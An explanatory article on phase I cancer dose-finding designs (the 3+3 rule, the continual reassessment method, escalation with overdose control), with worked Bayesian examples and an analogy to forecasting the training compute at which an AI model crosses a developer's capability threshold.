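# Model-based dose-finding designs and forecasting AI capabilities before a training run

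## Two problems of choosing the next step: drug doses and training runs

Model-based dose-finding designs are statistical procedures for the earliest trials of a new drug in people. Doctors raise the dose in steps. After each step, a statistician refits a curve that relates the dose to the risk of severe side effects, and the curve guides the choice of the next dose. Developers of large AI models also work in steps and fit curves. They train small models, measure what those models can do, and extrapolate to a much larger model before paying to train it. In both cases, someone has to decide how large the next step should be before seeing its results. Statisticians have worked on the medical version for decades, so it is the easier place to start.

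### Phase I cancer trials

Most of the dose-finding literature concerns cancer. A phase I trial is often the first time that people receive a drug, and in cancer those people are typically late-stage patients for whom other therapies have failed, as Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013) explain in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*. Patients enter the trial in small groups, or cohorts, commonly of three, and everyone in a cohort gets the same dose. Doctors watch, usually through the first cycle of treatment, for a **dose-limiting toxicity (DLT)**, a side effect that the investigators defined in advance as too severe to accept. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, give the usual cut-off as grade 3 or higher on a standard scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). Each patient is recorded as having a DLT or not, so the result for a cohort of three is the number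 of patients who had one, from 0 to 3.

Cancer trials accept some DLTs on the assumption, which comes from chemotherapy, that a drug's benefit rises with its toxicity, so the highest dose patients can tolerate is also the one most likely to help them. Investigators therefore choose a **target toxicity level**, the share of patients with a DLT that the trial accepts. It is often between 20 and 35%, according to Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*. The **maximum tolerated dose (MTD)** is the dose at which the chance of a DLT equals that target. With a target of 25%, one patient in four would have a DLT at the MTD. The MTD therefore depends on the investigators' choice of target as well as on the drug, and raising the target from 20 to 33% raises the MTD.

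A dose-finding trial can raise the dose too fast, causing severe and sometimes fatal harm, or too slowly, leaving people with advanced cancer on an ineffective dose for weeks they may not have. In *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009) say the guiding principle is to expose few patients to doses too low to help, while preserving safety and recruiting quickly. The choice of dose also affects patients after the trial, because later and larger trials usually adopt it.

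How much the second error matters depends on the drug. The FDA, the US drug regulator, explained in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) that the search for the MTD suited older chemotherapies, whose effects rise steeply with dose. Many newer drugs act on one molecular pathway, and a dose below the MTD may work about as well with fewer side effects. Jain, Lee and colleagues reported in *Phase I Oncology Studies* (2010) that in the era of such drugs, patients on lower doses did not fare worse. In about half of the dose-escalation trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, the investigators never reached an MTD. So the FDA now wants developers to compare several doses and weigh benefit as well as harm. The comparison with AI concerns the older designs, which look only for the MTD.

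### The 3+3 rule

The commonest way to run such a trial needs no statistics. The 3+3 rule goes back at least to a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972, and the version that Jaki and colleagues set out runs as follows:

1. Treat three patients at the starting dose.
2. If none of them has a DLT, give the next three patients the next dose up.
3. If exactly one has a DLT, treat three more at the same dose. Move up if none of the three new patients has one; otherwise stop.
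4. If two or three of the first three have a DLT, stop.

When the trial stops, the investigators usually declare the next lower dose to be the MTD. Some versions require six patients to have been treated at that dose first. The investigators set the doses before the trial begins, commonly with increases that shrink as the dose rises: 100%, 67%, 50%, 40%, and then 33% for each later step.

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in advanced gastric cancer that combined a fixed dose of docetaxel with rising doses of 5-FU. The first dose of 5-FU, 250 mg per square metre of body surface a day, caused no dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). At 500 mg, one patient had a DLT, so the investigators gave three more patients the same dose, and none of them had one. The investigators then went up to 750 mg, stopped after two patients had DLTs,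 and recommended 500 mg.

The 3+3 rule appeals mainly because it is easy to follow, and a clinical team can write it into a protocol without a statistician. Stockton, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving or immutable*, found it in 80.5% of dose-escalation trials in solid tumours that began enrolling between 2010 and 2020, and Li and colleagues found it in about 74% of oncology trials published from 2020 to 2022. But when Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) classified 722 methodological papers in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, they found that rules of the 3+3 type made up less than a tenth of newly proposed designs, while designs that fit a model made up more than 60%.

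Statisticians have two main complaints about the rule. One is that it uses only the data from the current dose, which come from very few patients. Jaki and colleagues calculate that when one of three patients has a DLT, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. Even six patients do not narrow it much. In the gastric cancer trial, one of six patients had a DLT at the recommended dose of 500 mg, and the same calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.4% to 64%. If risk rises with dose, the results at 250 mg and 750 mg also carried information about the risk at 500 mg, but the rule cannot combine them with the results from those six patients.

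The other complaint is that nobody using the rule names a target. One can still work out what it does at a given level of risk. If the true chance of a DLT at the current dose is *p*, the trial moves up when none of three patients has a DLT, or when one of the first three does and none of the next three. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, write the probability of moving up as

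(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵.

A dose has a 91% chance of passing if its true risk is 10%, a 60% chance if the risk is 25%, and a 31% chance if the risk is 40%. Most trials would consider a 40% risk far too high. The trial can also stop too early, and this becomes more likely as the number of doses grows. If five successive doses each carry a risk of only 10%, the trial has about a 39% chance of stopping at one of them.

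Ananthakrishnan and colleagues estimate that the 3+3 rule implicitly targets a toxicity rate between 17 and 26%, or about 17% for versions that allow the dose to be lowered. A team that would accept 33% cannot adjust the rule to aim for that rate. Stockton and colleagues credit the rule with low rates of treatment-related death. That is a real merit, but it is weak evidence that the rule finds the right dose, because few deaths are expected when the target is at the bottom of the usual range. Jaki and colleagues cite a comparison in which 35% of patients received the best dose under 3+3 and 55% under Bayesian adaptive designs. The best known of these designs is the continual reassessment method (CRM), which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) proposed and which fits one curve to data from all the patients treated so far.

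### Training runs and capability thresholds

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In a training run, a program feeds the model text. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. **Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run.

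Developers count compute in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude, because their gains depend much more on the factor by which compute grows than on the number of operations they add. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations is one order of magnitude, and so is going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step adds ten times as many operations. A fourfold increase is about 0.6 orders of magnitude. The convention for drug doses looks cautious on this scale, since its first step, a doubling, is about 0.3 orders of magnitude and its later steps of 33% are about 0.12 each.

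The most direct measure of a training run is the **loss**, which records how badly the model predicts text. For each word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and it is usually averaged over many words. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6, so lower is better. Users and safety evaluators, however, care about the **downstream score**, which is the model's result on a task or benchmark, such as the share of a set of programming problems it solves. The loss and the downstream score are related, but the loss does not determine the score, and this causes much of the difficulty in forecasting.

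A **capability threshold** is a level of a dangerous ability at which a developer has said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published safety policies by March 2025, and nine of the policies contained such thresholds. The most common ones concerned help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with only a basic technical education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Few of the thresholds were test scores. Microsoft described its own as qualitative and defended this as allowing flexibility, while xAI's draft relied on benchmarks. Evaluators therefore often have to judge, after many tests, whether a model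 has crossed a threshold, which makes crossing one a less definite event than a DLT.

A developer has several reasons to want to know, before a costly run begins, whether the model will cross a capability threshold. The run spends money and computer time whatever the model turns out to be able to do. Safeguards also take time to build, and a company that discovers the crossing only after training already has the model it meant to prepare for. METR found that most of the policies promised measures to keep outsiders from stealing a model's parameters, and seven of the twelve set conditions for halting development if dangerous abilities arrived before the protections did. The developer would therefore like to know the **threshold compute**, written γ (gamma), which is the training compute at which a model first crosses a given capability threshold. Like the MTD, γ is unknown at the outset, and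 the developer has to estimate it from steps that it hopes lie below it. γ also depends on the training recipe, so better data or a better training method can change it.

### The shared problem, and how to learn from few observations

Doctors choosing a drug dose and developers planning a training run both face an unknown curve that rises with the dose or the scale of the run. Observations are expensive, so there are few, and most come from the low end, where a mistake does the least damage. Going too far does harm, but going too cautiously leaves patients on useless doses or spends money on training runs that reveal little. Each step should be a good choice in its own right and also help show where to go next.

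Applying the medical methods to AI training means treating training compute as the dose and crossing a capability threshold as the harm. Both are simplifications, because a model's abilities depend on more than compute, and crossing a threshold does not itself hurt anyone.

With so few observations, it matters a great deal how one combines them with what one already believed. Bayes' rule is the standard way. It starts from a **prior**, the probability that one gives to each hypothesis before the new data arrive. The **likelihood** is the probability of seeing those data if a given hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the **posterior**, the probability of each hypothesis after the data:

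posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses).

In a hypothetical case, a doctor thinks a dose carries a DLT risk of either 10% or 40% and considers both equally likely. Three patients receive the dose, and one has a DLT. If the risk is *p*, the probability of exactly one DLT in three patients is 3*p*(1 − *p*)².

| True risk | Prior | Likelihood of one DLT in three | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
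|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.243 | 0.1215 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.432 | 0.2160 | 0.64 |

The doctor now gives the higher risk a probability of 64%. Suppose three more patients receive the same dose and none has a DLT. The posterior from the first cohort becomes the prior for the second, and the probability of the higher risk falls to about 35%. The 3+3 rule would now raise the dose. A doctor using Bayes' rule would still have to decide whether a 35% chance that the current dose is already dangerous is tolerable, and the answer could depend on the drug.

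The prior strongly affects the result. If the doctor had begun with only a 20% probability for the higher risk, the first cohort would have raised it to 31% instead of 64%. This influence is useful when the prior rests on good evidence, such as trials of a related drug, but dangerous when it rests on wishful thinking.

Actual designs replace the two hypotheses with a family of curves, and each curve assigns a risk to every dose. A result at one dose changes the probabilities of the curves, which changes the estimated risk at all the other doses, including doses no patient has received yet.

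## How the continual reassessment method chooses the next dose

The CRM uses about the simplest family of curves that could do the job, one in which a single number fixes the whole curve. Before the trial, the investigators write down a guess at the DLT risk of every dose. This list of guesses is the **skeleton**. In the power model, one of several versions in use, the risk at dose *i* is

*pᵢ*ᵃ

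where *pᵢ* is the guess for that dose and *a* is a positive number that the trial has to estimate. If *a* is 1, the guesses were right. Because they are fractions between 0 and 1, a larger *a* lowers every risk and a smaller *a* raises every risk. A guess of 33% becomes 11% if *a* is 2, and 57% if *a* is 0.5. Every result therefore moves the estimates at all the doses in the same direction.

The formula doesn't include the amount of drug, so only the skeleton carries information about how far apart two doses are. Investigators can base the skeleton on earlier trials or clinical experience. They can also use software to calculate one from the target, the dose they expect to be the MTD, and an "indifference interval", the range of risks they would accept at the MTD, such as 20 to 30% around a target of 25%. According to Wheeler and colleagues, guesses that are too close together slow the escalation,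 and guesses that are too far apart make it harder for the trial to find the MTD.

The investigators also need a prior for *a*. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher suggested an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, as O'Quigley and Conaway (2010) recount in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*. The trial then repeats a short cycle:

1. Treat a cohort and count the DLTs.
2. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each value of *a*.
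3. For each dose, average the risk over all the values of *a*, weighting each by its posterior probability.
4. Give the next cohort the dose whose average risk is closest to the target.

In the original version, a cohort was one patient, and the first patient received the dose whose guessed toxicity rate was closest to the target rate. The next patient always gets the dose that the investigators would name as the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) if the trial had to stop then.

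The simplest stopping rule is to stop after a fixed number of patients. Investigators may also stop when a set number of patients in a row have received the same dose, or when the next few patients would almost certainly receive that dose whatever their outcomes. For safety, many trials also stop if even the lowest dose is probably too toxic. Wheeler and colleagues suggest stopping when that probability reaches 90%.

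### A worked example

With only three possible values of *a*, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The skeleton is 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.33 and 0.50, and the target is 0.33. The investigators' prior, invented for this example, gives equal probability to *a* being 0.5, 1 or 2.

| Dose | Risk if *a* = 0.5 | Risk if *a* = 1 | Risk if *a* = 2 | Average before the trial | Average after 0 DLTs in 3 at dose 1 | Average after 1 more cohort, with 1 DLT in 3 at dose 3 |
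|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Three patients receive dose 1 and none has a DLT. The probability of this result is (1 − 0.22)³, or about 0.47, if *a* is 0.5. It is 0.86 if *a* is 1 and 0.99 if *a* is 2. The three values started out equally likely, so dividing each of these numbers by their sum gives the posterior: 0.20, 0.37 and 0.43. The estimated risk at dose 4 is then

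0.20 × 0.57 + 0.37 × 0.33 + 0.43 × 0.11 ≈ 0.28.

The estimated probability of toxicity is 0.14 at dose 3 and 0.43 at dose 5. Dose 4 is closest to the target of 0.33, so the rule moves from dose 1 to dose 4, skipping doses 2 and 3, which nobody has received.

The three patients' results had little to do with the jump. The skeleton already put dose 4 closest to the target before the trial began, and three good results at the lowest dose were unlikely to change that. The posterior still gives a 20% probability to the curve on which dose 4 causes DLTs in 57% of patients. This probability affects the CRM's choice only through the average. Escalation with overdose control, the subject of the next section, limits it directly.

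The size of the jump also depends on how the risks are calculated. To save computation, the 1990 version averaged *a* and put the result into the curve, instead of averaging the risks themselves. Here the posterior mean of *a* is 1.33, which gives a risk of 0.23 at dose 4 and 0.40 at dose 5. Dose 5 is now closer to the target than dose 4, so with the same prior and the same three patients, the next cohort would receive the highest dose in the trial.

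Suppose the investigators decide against the jump and give the second cohort dose 3, and one of the three patients has a DLT. That result has a probability of 0.44 if *a* is 0.5, 0.33 if *a* is 1, and 0.06 if *a* is 2. Multiplying by the previous posterior and rescaling gives new posterior probabilities of 0.37, 0.51 and 0.12. Every estimated risk rises. The estimate is now 0.22 for dose 3 and 0.40 for dose 4. Dose 4 is still closer to the target of 0.33, so the rule selects it again. Some trials use a stricter rule and choose the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target without exceeding it. Under that rule, the next cohort would also get dose 3.

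### A trial in leukaemia

The skeleton in this example comes from a trial that a French team ran between 2001 and 2003. *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* (Lévy, Zohar and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. The team tested ssHHT, a semisynthetic form of an existing leukaemia drug, in patients with advanced leukaemia. They chose five doses: 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square metre of body surface a day. The target toxicity rate was 33%. Instead of the power model, the statisticians used a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, and had only its slope to estimate. They treated patients in cohorts of three and started at the lowest dose, although 5 mg was the dose closest to the target in the skeleton.

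| Cohort | Dose given (mg/m²) | DLTs | Estimated risk at 3 mg | at 5 mg | at 6 mg | Closest to 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.11 | 6 mg |
| 2 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 5 mg |
| 3 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 5 mg |
| 4 | 5 | 0 of 3 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 5 mg |
| 5 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 5 mg |
| 6 | 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 5 mg |

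After three patients received 0.5 mg without a DLT, the model's recommended next dose was 6 mg, twelve times as much. The investigators declined on ethical grounds and gave 3 mg, which was still a sixfold increase and skipped the 1 mg dose.

The first row of the table deserves some suspicion, because the estimated risk at 5 mg fell from 33% to 3.5% after only three patients had received a tenth of that dose. The prior explains most of this drop. It was exponential with a mean of 1, so it had a long tail of large slopes, and in this model a large slope means the drug is almost harmless at low and middling doses. Treating three patients without incident made small slopes unlikely but didn't affect the tail, so the average slope rose. The five published estimates all fit a single curve with a slope of about 1.7. O'Quigley and Conaway write that this prior was meant for simple trials with no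 more than six doses, and that its behaviour in other trials can be "alarming". But the leukaemia trial was a simple one with five doses, and Wheeler and colleagues say that its statisticians chose the prior after extensive simulations.

In the second cohort, one of three patients at 3 mg had a DLT, which raised the estimated risk at 5 mg to 39%, close to the 40% in the hand-worked example. The recommended dose did not change after that. The trial stopped after 18 patients, when the statisticians calculated that three more would be expected to shift the estimated risk at 5 mg by less than 5%. Four of the 12 patients treated at 5 mg had DLTs. Lévy and colleagues named 5 mg as the MTD, with an estimated risk of 36.1% and a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true risk with 95% probability, given the model and the data) from 15.8 to 58.6%. Even with 12 patients at that dose, the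 interval ran from about half the target risk to nearly twice it.

The four DLTs at 5 mg were a life-threatening fungal lung infection, severe fluid retention with vomiting of blood, a skin rash and scalp pain. The model gave all four equal weight. Two patients had complete remissions and a third returned to an earlier phase of the disease, all at 5 mg.

Wheeler and colleagues estimate that under the 3+3 rule, nine patients would have received doses below 5 mg, compared with six under the CRM, and no more than six would have received 5 mg. Nine may be too low, because a DLT in one of the first three patients at 3 mg would have required treating three more at that dose, for a total of twelve. The 3+3 rule might also have led to a worse result, because only one of the first six patients at 5 mg had a DLT, so the rule would have sent the next cohort to 6 mg, where the final estimate of the DLT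 risk was 53%.

### Limits on how fast the dose can rise

The French investigators used their own judgment to overrule their model. By then, statisticians had already proposed rules to do this automatically. Clinicians had objected that the original CRM could raise the dose in large steps and that it started at the dose the skeleton indicated, which might be badly wrong. In *Understanding the Continual Reassessment Method for Dose Finding Studies*, Garrett-Mayer (2005) says the first objection has some merit but thinks the second is unfair, since other designs choose their starting dose in much the same way.

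Most trials now start low. Goodman and colleagues proposed in the 1990s that a trial should always begin at the lowest dose, proceed much like a 3+3 trial until the first DLT, and only then use the curve to choose doses. Other teams start higher, but still below the dose they expect to be the MTD. In the Viola trial of a two-drug treatment for leukaemia, for example, the investigators expected the fourth of seven doses to be the MTD and started at the third.

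Goodman's version also included the **no-skipping rule**, which lets the dose rise by only one level at a time but fall by several. In the worked example, the second cohort would receive dose 2 instead of dose 4. In the leukaemia trial, it would have received 1 mg. The rule makes trials larger and longer. When Möller compared three versions of the CRM, the original treated too many patients at high doses, and the version that only banned skipping needed many more patients than the other two to finish. How much the rule limits an increase also depends on how the investigators spaced the doses, since going up one level could mean a 20% increase or a tripling.

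Faries added that if the last patient had a DLT, the next patient should not receive a higher dose, whatever the model recommends. In most set-ups the CRM's recommendations satisfy this rule automatically, because a DLT raises every estimated risk, but a trial can break it after someone has overridden the model. In the leukaemia trial, the last of the three patients at 3 mg had the DLT, and the next cohort received 5 mg. The model's recommendation had dropped from 6 mg to 5 mg, and the dose went up only because the investigators had been holding it below the recommendation.

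The last safeguard is a committee of clinicians and researchers. Wheeler and colleagues recommend that the statistician report the updated risks and the proposed dose to the committee, which decides whether to follow the proposal. Its members can consider side effects that fell short of a DLT, which are not in the model's data. A team can also look for problems in advance by listing the dose the model would recommend after every possible result of the first few cohorts. In the leukaemia trial, the first line of such a list would have shown the jump from 0.5 to 6 mg.

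### Why the wrong curve can lead to the right dose

Nobody believes that a drug's true risks follow a skeleton raised to a power, but O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher argued in *Continual reassessment method* that the curve only has to be roughly right near the target. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a simulated trial of 16 patients that illustrates this. The target risk was 20%. The skeleton put the MTD at dose 3, but the true risk there was 45%, and the best dose was dose 2, with a risk of 22%. After nine patients the method chose dose 2 and stayed there, and its final estimate of the risk at that dose was 21.2%, which was almost exactly right. By then dose 1 no longer mattered, and the same fitted curve put its risk at about 15%, five times the true 3%.

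This happens because the method keeps returning to the dose it estimates is closest to the target. As patients accumulate at one dose, the share of them with DLTs approaches the true risk at that dose. Because *a* can take any positive value, some curve passes exactly through that point. The trial stays at that dose if this curve also puts it closest to the target. Otherwise it moves to another dose, where the same test applies.

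Shen and O'Quigley proved in 1996 that under certain conditions this process converges to the MTD as the number of patients grows without limit. Their proof covers the version of the CRM that fits *a* by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior and chooses the value that makes the data most probable. Chen and Mozgunov (2024) list the conditions in *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions*. Several are mild. The model's risk must rise with the dose, and changing *a* must move the risk at every dose smoothly and in one direction. The true risks must rise from each dose to the next, and one dose must have exactly the target risk. The parameter *a* must also meet technical requirements, such as lying within a finite range.

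The remaining condition is much harder to satisfy. Take any dose, find the curve that passes through its true risk, and see which dose that curve puts closest to the target. The answer has to be the true MTD, and it has to be so for every dose in the trial. An invented set of true risks for the skeleton of the worked example shows how easily this fails:

| Dose | True risk (invented) | Value of *a* that fits it | Dose that this curve puts closest to 33% |
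|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.31 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 3 |

The MTD is dose 4, and the skeleton has its risk exactly right, yet three of the five doses lead to a dose other than 4. The trial would still reach dose 4 in the long run, because a trial at dose 1 or 2 moves up, a trial at dose 5 moves down, and only a trial at dose 4 stays where it is. In 2002 Cheung and Chappell suggested that a trial will settle on the MTD if the MTD leads to itself, every dose below it leads to a higher dose, and every dose above it leads to a lower one. Oron, Azriel and Hoff (2009), in *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs*, still called this an unproven conjecture. Chen and Mozgunov state it as a sufficient condition.

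Even the weaker condition can fail. If the true risk at dose 5 were 40% instead of 60%, the curve through that point would put dose 5 closest to the target, and a trial that reached dose 5 could stay there permanently. Patients would then face a 40% risk instead of the 33% the investigators wanted. Such errors tend to be modest, because a trial can settle on a wrong dose only if that dose's risk is fairly near the target. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) uses the indifference interval to express the same idea, that the CRM ends at the MTD when the risks of neighbouring doses are far apart but may end at a neighbour when they are close together.

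Shen and O'Quigley's 1996 proof that the CRM converges under a wrong model depends on conditions that people often leave out when they cite it. Oron and colleagues generated 2,500 random dose-toxicity curves for trials with five doses and another 2,500 for trials with ten. Shen and O'Quigley's conditions held far less often than the conditions for a rival design to converge. The rival design fits no curve and checks whether the DLT rate at the current dose lies in a set interval.

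A second parameter would make the curve more flexible, but it would not necessarily help. Once a trial has settled on one dose, its data can determine only the risk at that dose, and infinitely many pairs of parameters give the same risk there. O'Quigley and Conaway therefore consider a single parameter necessary. Someone who needs the whole curve, for example to predict the risk at a dose far above any yet given, still has reason to want a second parameter. Wheeler and colleagues say that two-parameter models probably estimate the whole curve better but take longer to find the MTD.

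This depends on repeatedly treating patients at or near the MTD, so that new data soon correct a wrong estimate there. An AI developer who plans to stay below the threshold compute γ would not get that correction.

### How often it finds the right dose

A phase I trial usually has 15 to 30 patients, far too few for a theorem about unlimited numbers to settle much. Statisticians therefore simulate trials with known risks and count how often each design picks the right dose. In one example from Wages (2017), in *Designs for phase I oncology trials*, the four doses have true risks of 1, 9, 20 and 36%, and the target is 20%. He ran 1,000 simulated CRM trials of 24 patients each and compared them with a theoretical limit on accuracy, which a simulator can calculate because it has the true risks. The formula of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues for the chance of moving up gives the exact figures for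 a plain 3+3 trial that starts at the lowest of the same doses:

| Dose selected | True risk | CRM | 3+3 | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 26.5% | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| 3 (the MTD) | 20% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 36% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 16.8% |

The CRM finds the MTD in 57% of trials, compared with 41% for the 3+3 rule. It also gives 46% of patients the MTD and 11% the dose above it, compared with about 29% and 21% under the 3+3 rule. In both designs, about 15 or 16% of patients have a DLT.

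Some of the CRM's advantage in this comparison comes from having nearly twice as many patients, since a 3+3 trial with these risks treats only 13 on average. But a 3+3 trial could not use the extra patients, because its own rule determines when it stops. A target of 20% also suits the 3+3 design well, since it lies within the range that the rule implicitly targets. The rule does much worse with a target of 33%. If the true risks had exactly matched the skeleton of the leukaemia trial, a 3+3 trial would have selected the dose with a 33% risk only 26% of the time, and the dose below it, with a 15% risk, 41% of the time.

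A simulation under a single set of true risks proves little, and whoever runs it can choose risks that suit a favoured design. Wages points out that a design that always selects dose 3 looks perfect when dose 3 is the MTD. Surveys over many sets of risks are more convincing. He cites one by Cheung in which the CRM picked the right dose 86% as often as the theoretical limit allows. In another, which he and two colleagues ran over 18 sets of risks with 20 to 30 patients, the CRM reached 91% of the limit on an index that also credits near misses. These results leave little room for another design to improve on the CRM at finding the MTD. They also show that anyone can learn only so much from two dozen yes-or-no results. In the example above, even a design that reached the theoretical limit would miss the MTD in more than a third of trials.

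### Slow uptake

Few trials have used the CRM. Wheeler and colleagues cite a count in which 20 of 1,235 phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006 (1.6%) used any model-based design. In a later count, 92 of 1,712 trials published between 2008 and 2014 (5.4%) used one, and 59 of those (about 3.4% of the total) used the CRM. The CRM's share has probably grown since, but it cannot be very large, because only about a quarter of the trials in Li and colleagues' review used anything other than 3+3, and some of those used newer designs that need no curve.

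The reasons are mostly practical. A CRM trial needs a statistician from the planning stage onwards and simulations before the first patient enrols. Garrett-Mayer thinks clinicians trust the 3+3 rule mainly because it is so widely used, and that it is generally no safer than the CRM. Wheeler and colleagues also found that clinicians feared they would be unable to overrule the model, although the French team had overruled it after its first three patients.

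## How escalation with overdose control limits the risk of a step

The CRM chooses doses by their average estimated risk. In 1998 Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed **escalation with overdose control (EWOC)**, which limits the probability that the next dose is above the MTD. Its unknown quantity is the MTD itself, written γ. After each patient or cohort, the statistician works out the posterior for γ and finds the dose *x* at which

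P(γ < *x*, given the data) = α.

The next patient receives that dose, which is the α-quantile of the posterior. The limit α is called the **feasibility bound**. If α is 0.25, then under the model the next dose has a one in four chance of exceeding the MTD.

### The price of an overdose

The rule follows from a view about how bad it is to miss the MTD in each direction. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, give the loss from treating a patient at dose *x* as

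- α(γ − *x*) if the dose is at or below the MTD
- (1 − α)(*x* − γ) if the dose is above the MTD.

Nobody knows γ, so the investigators minimise the loss they expect on average. Let *F*(*x*) be the posterior probability that the MTD lies below *x*, and suppose they raise the dose by one small unit. With probability 1 − *F*(*x*), the MTD is higher still, and the increase saves α by reducing the underdose. With probability *F*(*x*), the increase adds to an overdose and costs 1 − α. The expected loss therefore changes by

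(1 − α)*F*(*x*) − α(1 − *F*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) − α.

Raising the dose helps until *F*(*x*) reaches α and does harm after that, so the best dose is the one where *F*(*x*) equals α. This is the EWOC dose.

Escalation with overdose control weights one unit of overdose (1 − α)/α times as heavily as one unit of underdose. The ratio is three when α is 0.25 and nine when α is 0.10. When α is 0.50, the two errors have equal weight and the patient receives the median of the posterior. Investigators who find the probability limit α hard to choose can instead ask how many milligrams of underdosing they would accept to avoid one milligram of overdosing.

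The loss is linear, so exceeding the MTD by 100 mg counts as ten times as bad as exceeding it by 10 mg. That is too lenient for a drug whose side effects turn lethal just above the MTD. With this loss, the chosen dose also doesn't depend on how far below it the MTD might be. If new evidence moved the lowest quarter of the posterior from just under the chosen dose to near zero, the 0.25-quantile would not change. Investigators will pick the same dose whether they measure doses in milligrams or logarithms, although the three-to-one weighting of overdoses against underdoses then applies to different units.

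### The worked example again

The hand-worked CRM example had a target of 33% and three possible curves, with *a* equal to 0.5, 1 or 2. A dose is an overdose if its risk on the true curve is above 33%, so the probability that a dose is an overdose is the total posterior probability of the curves on which its risk is above 33%.

| Dose | Curves that make it an overdose | Before the trial | After 0 DLTs in 3 at dose 1 | After 1 more cohort, with 1 DLT in 3 at dose 3 |
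|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | *a* = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 4 | *a* = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 5 | *a* = 0.5 or 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

When a trial has only a few fixed doses, the simplest version of EWOC gives the highest dose whose overdose probability is no more than α. With α at 0.25, the second cohort would receive dose 4, just as under the CRM. So a team using EWOC still needs a no-skipping rule to prevent the jump from dose 1.

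However, EWOC makes the jump depend on the first cohort's results. The CRM favoured dose 4 before anyone had received the drug, but EWOC ruled it out at that stage because its overdose probability was 0.33. One patient without a DLT at dose 1 would have lowered that probability to 0.29, which is still too high, and a second would have lowered it to 0.24.

The designs recommend different doses after the second cohort. One DLT in three patients at dose 3 raises the overdose probability to 0.37 for both dose 3 and dose 4, and EWOC goes down to dose 2, whereas the CRM would go up to dose 4.

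Doses 3 and 4 have the same overdose probability even though, on the dangerous curve, one causes DLTs in 39% of patients and the other in 57%. Dose 2 has an overdose probability of zero because its DLT risk on that curve is 32%, just below the level that counts as an overdose. Real trials use a continuous range of curves, which smooths out these jumps, but the rule still limits only the probability that a dose is above the MTD, not how far above it the dose might be.

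### The first few patients

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks used a two-parameter logistic curve, which they expressed through two quantities that clinicians can discuss, γ and the DLT risk at the lowest dose, ρ₀. Tighiouart and Rogatko say that the clinicians they worked with over more than ten years of designing EWOC trials never chose a one-parameter version, because the clinicians were too unsure of ρ₀ to fix it in advance.

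A common prior treats all values of γ between the lowest and highest permitted doses as equally likely, and likewise all values of ρ₀ between zero and the target. The first patient receives the lowest dose, and a DLT in that patient stops the trial. Under this prior, the absence of a DLT changes the distribution of ρ₀ but not that of γ. The second patient's dose therefore comes entirely from the prior and lies a fraction α of the way up the permitted range.

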